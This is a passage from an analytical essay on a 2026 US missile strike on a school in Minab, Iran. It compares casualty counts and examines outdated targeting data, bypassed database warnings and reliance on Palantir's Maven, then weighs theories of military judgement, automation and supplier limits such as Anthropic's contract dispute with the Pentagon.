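The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school building and its grounds, but the Associated Press could not verify how many munitions struck it. Accounts of the death toll differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign reporters out. The most careful count comes from Airwars, a London group that spent months identifying victims and named 157 of them. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the Iranian prosecutor's figures from Minab, and *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) gives those of Iranian state media.

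| Account | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, in the Associated Press | 157 to 168 | 123 named |
| Minab's prosecutor, in DeCamp | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| *Kill Chain* | 175 to 180 | Most |

The state media figure may come from a confusion, because the Associated Press reports that the same media gave 168 as the total for adults and children.

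American commanders aimed to paralyse Iran's armed forces before those forces could respond, and the naval branch of the Revolutionary Guard was high on their list of targets. Nobody has suggested that they meant to attack a school. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Guard base. But the commanders also intended the attack to be fast. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets.

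The main targeting database was badly out of date. It still listed the site as military, although satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database. Accounts vary on how much the analyst understood. The Los Angeles Times reports that the analyst remarked on modifications to the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. Either way, the people choosing targets seven years later did not know about the changes. The Decoder reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its replacement is years behind schedule.

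Commanders may still have had a warning. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed database notices that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these notices as repeated prompts to verify the information again, built into the platform staff use to develop targets. If this is right, somebody judged that speed was worth the risk of acting on old information. That person would not have known that this building was a school, just as the captain in the earlier example did not know which buses her weapon would hit. But anyone who waives a check on many old files at once has to expect some of them to be wrong.

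Two other checks were optional. In the first, which American targeting doctrine calls target vetting, staff test whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the operation, skipped it. The second was a review of the site by specialists in preventing civilian harm, which had become routine. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon programme for this work began in 2022 and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one by the time of the strike, and that nobody from it looked at the school.

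The same newspaper says it is unclear whether such a review would have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office from 2024, told the Associated Press that the office had been updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike, and that the cuts stopped this work. But he said everyone knew the lists were out of date while he was there, so the problem began before the cuts.

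Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all review a target, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in this site's military classification stayed high as it passed through these stages. Each reviewer could do the job properly and still approve the attack. A lawyer who believes the site is a naval headquarters will judge it a lawful target. A proportionality assessment would not have stopped the strike either, because planners who think a building contains only sailors expect no civilian deaths.

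The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why. This resembles the omission errors of the students in the flight simulator, who missed problems that the computer had not flagged. It is harder to reconcile with the CNN report. If the platform did show warnings and commanders bypassed them, they overruled it on that point rather than trusting it too much. Different people may have done each of these things, or one of the accounts may be wrong, but outsiders cannot tell without the inquiry's report.

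According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, however, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. Such checks were therefore technically possible, though this does not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide them earlier.

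The review has been very slow. Cohen reports that the first two stages of damage assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week. Commanders did not order the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally studies all the evidence. A US official replied that a separate investigation had replaced it. That investigation's findings reached Central Command in April, but in July President Trump still said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

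In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Pentagon officials intended to withhold their own report until after the 3 November elections. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news wrote that the causes of the strike were still not public. Nearly everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame to other offices or to the software.

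### Rival readings

Baker thinks public arguments about whether Claude chose the school missed the point. His explanation is a "bureaucratic double bind". An organisation that runs on formal procedure needs people who notice when a category no longer fits the case, but it cannot admit this because its authority depends on appearing to follow rules. So its people exercise judgement in meetings and arguments that look like delay, while seeming only to follow procedure. A reformer who wants speed sees no purpose in the delay and removes it, along with the judgement. Part of this argument comes from Porter's thesis about why weak institutions prefer numbers.

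John Fyfe, an American lieutenant colonel, studied the air operations centre in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some shifts, where they worked under tighter rules and stopped to reconsider risks before approving attacks. Those shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. Slower discussion may explain this result, but stricter rules could explain it equally well, and the British officers may have had fewer or easier targets.

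Another of his examples, however, shows that more time helps only if somebody uses it to check new information. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. CIA analysts had wanted to hit a Yugoslav military supply office 440 metres away. They had its street address but no coordinates, so they worked out the location from old maps. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database did not show it. Reviewers approved the target because earlier reviewers had done so. On the night of the strike an analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts, but could not say what harm he feared to civilians, and the attack went ahead. The mistake was very like the one at Minab, even though NATO had prepared slides and held many meetings.

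The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer, are more hopeful in "Prediction and Judgment" (2022). They argue that AI makes prediction easier, but that a military decision also needs data and judgement. They define judgement as knowing what one wants and what one would give up for it. As prediction gets easier, data and judgement become more valuable, just as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink. They therefore expect AI to make people more important in war, and they argue that whether an army should automate a task depends on both the data and the judgement involved.

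| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Automate | People and machines work together |
| Poor data | Automation is premature | People decide |

Minab seems to belong in the bottom left of the scheme. The aim of destroying naval headquarters was clear enough to turn into a list, which made the task look suitable for fast processing, but the data were years old. A commander following the scheme would have spent money on analysts and databases before speeding anything up.

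However, armies may not use more judgement even when it becomes more valuable. A business that underuses a valuable input loses money and may notice, but a command that cuts its civilian-harm team to one person saves on salaries while people in Minab suffer the consequences. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is a better guide to what a sensible army would do than to what a particular army will do.

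Anthony King, a British sociologist who studies armed forces, doubts that machines are taking over command. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) he argues that armies use AI mostly to help their staffs process data, plan operations and find targets. Commanders still decide, but they increasingly depend on technology companies, whose engineers work beside the soldiers. What is known of the Iran campaign supports him. People were involved at every stage, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir employs several former senior officers, some of whom have high-level clearances and work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. But King's account is compatible with a serious loss of judgement, because staff who are only "supported" by software may still stop asking questions that the software seems to have dealt with.

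The New Indian Express reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI helps his people get through vast amounts of information quickly and that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. No evidence contradicts his statement, which answers the fear that a computer attacked the school by itself. But it does not show whether the person with that authority had any reason to suspect that the building was a school. Under the tracking and tracing test described earlier, authority without such information is not enough for control.

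### Who sets the limits

American doctrine in 2026 still leaves targeting decisions to military commanders, who must distinguish military from civilian objects but can choose whether to have the intelligence vetted. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also called targeting a dying career and said that even in 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. Making vetting compulsory would therefore achieve little without more trained staff.

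Congress has so far concentrated on the review. According to The Straits Times, bills in both houses would require the Pentagon to hand over its report on Minab, and negotiators were still working on the final text in October.

A supplier can also try to set limits. In the weeks before the war, the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and moved to declare the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court. Within hours of the order,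 as *Kill Chain* notes, the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI, which said that its agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is strong. Voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company, and an army can hardly stop mid-war to ask a supplier whether an operation meets its terms. The opposing argument is that a company may refuse to sell something for a purpose it thinks dangerous, and that "any lawful purpose" offers little protection if the same department interprets the law, dismisses the officials who checked its compliance and keeps its investigations secret. A refusal also has limited effect when a competitor is willing to sell. For example, Google's withdrawal in 2018 delayed Maven but did not end it.

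Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have applied to the strike on the school, because it took place outside the United States and people authorized it. A ban on attacking any building whose file nobody has checked against recent pictures would have applied. A supplier could write that ban into a contract, but the Pentagon could then choose another supplier. Congress could also write the ban into law.
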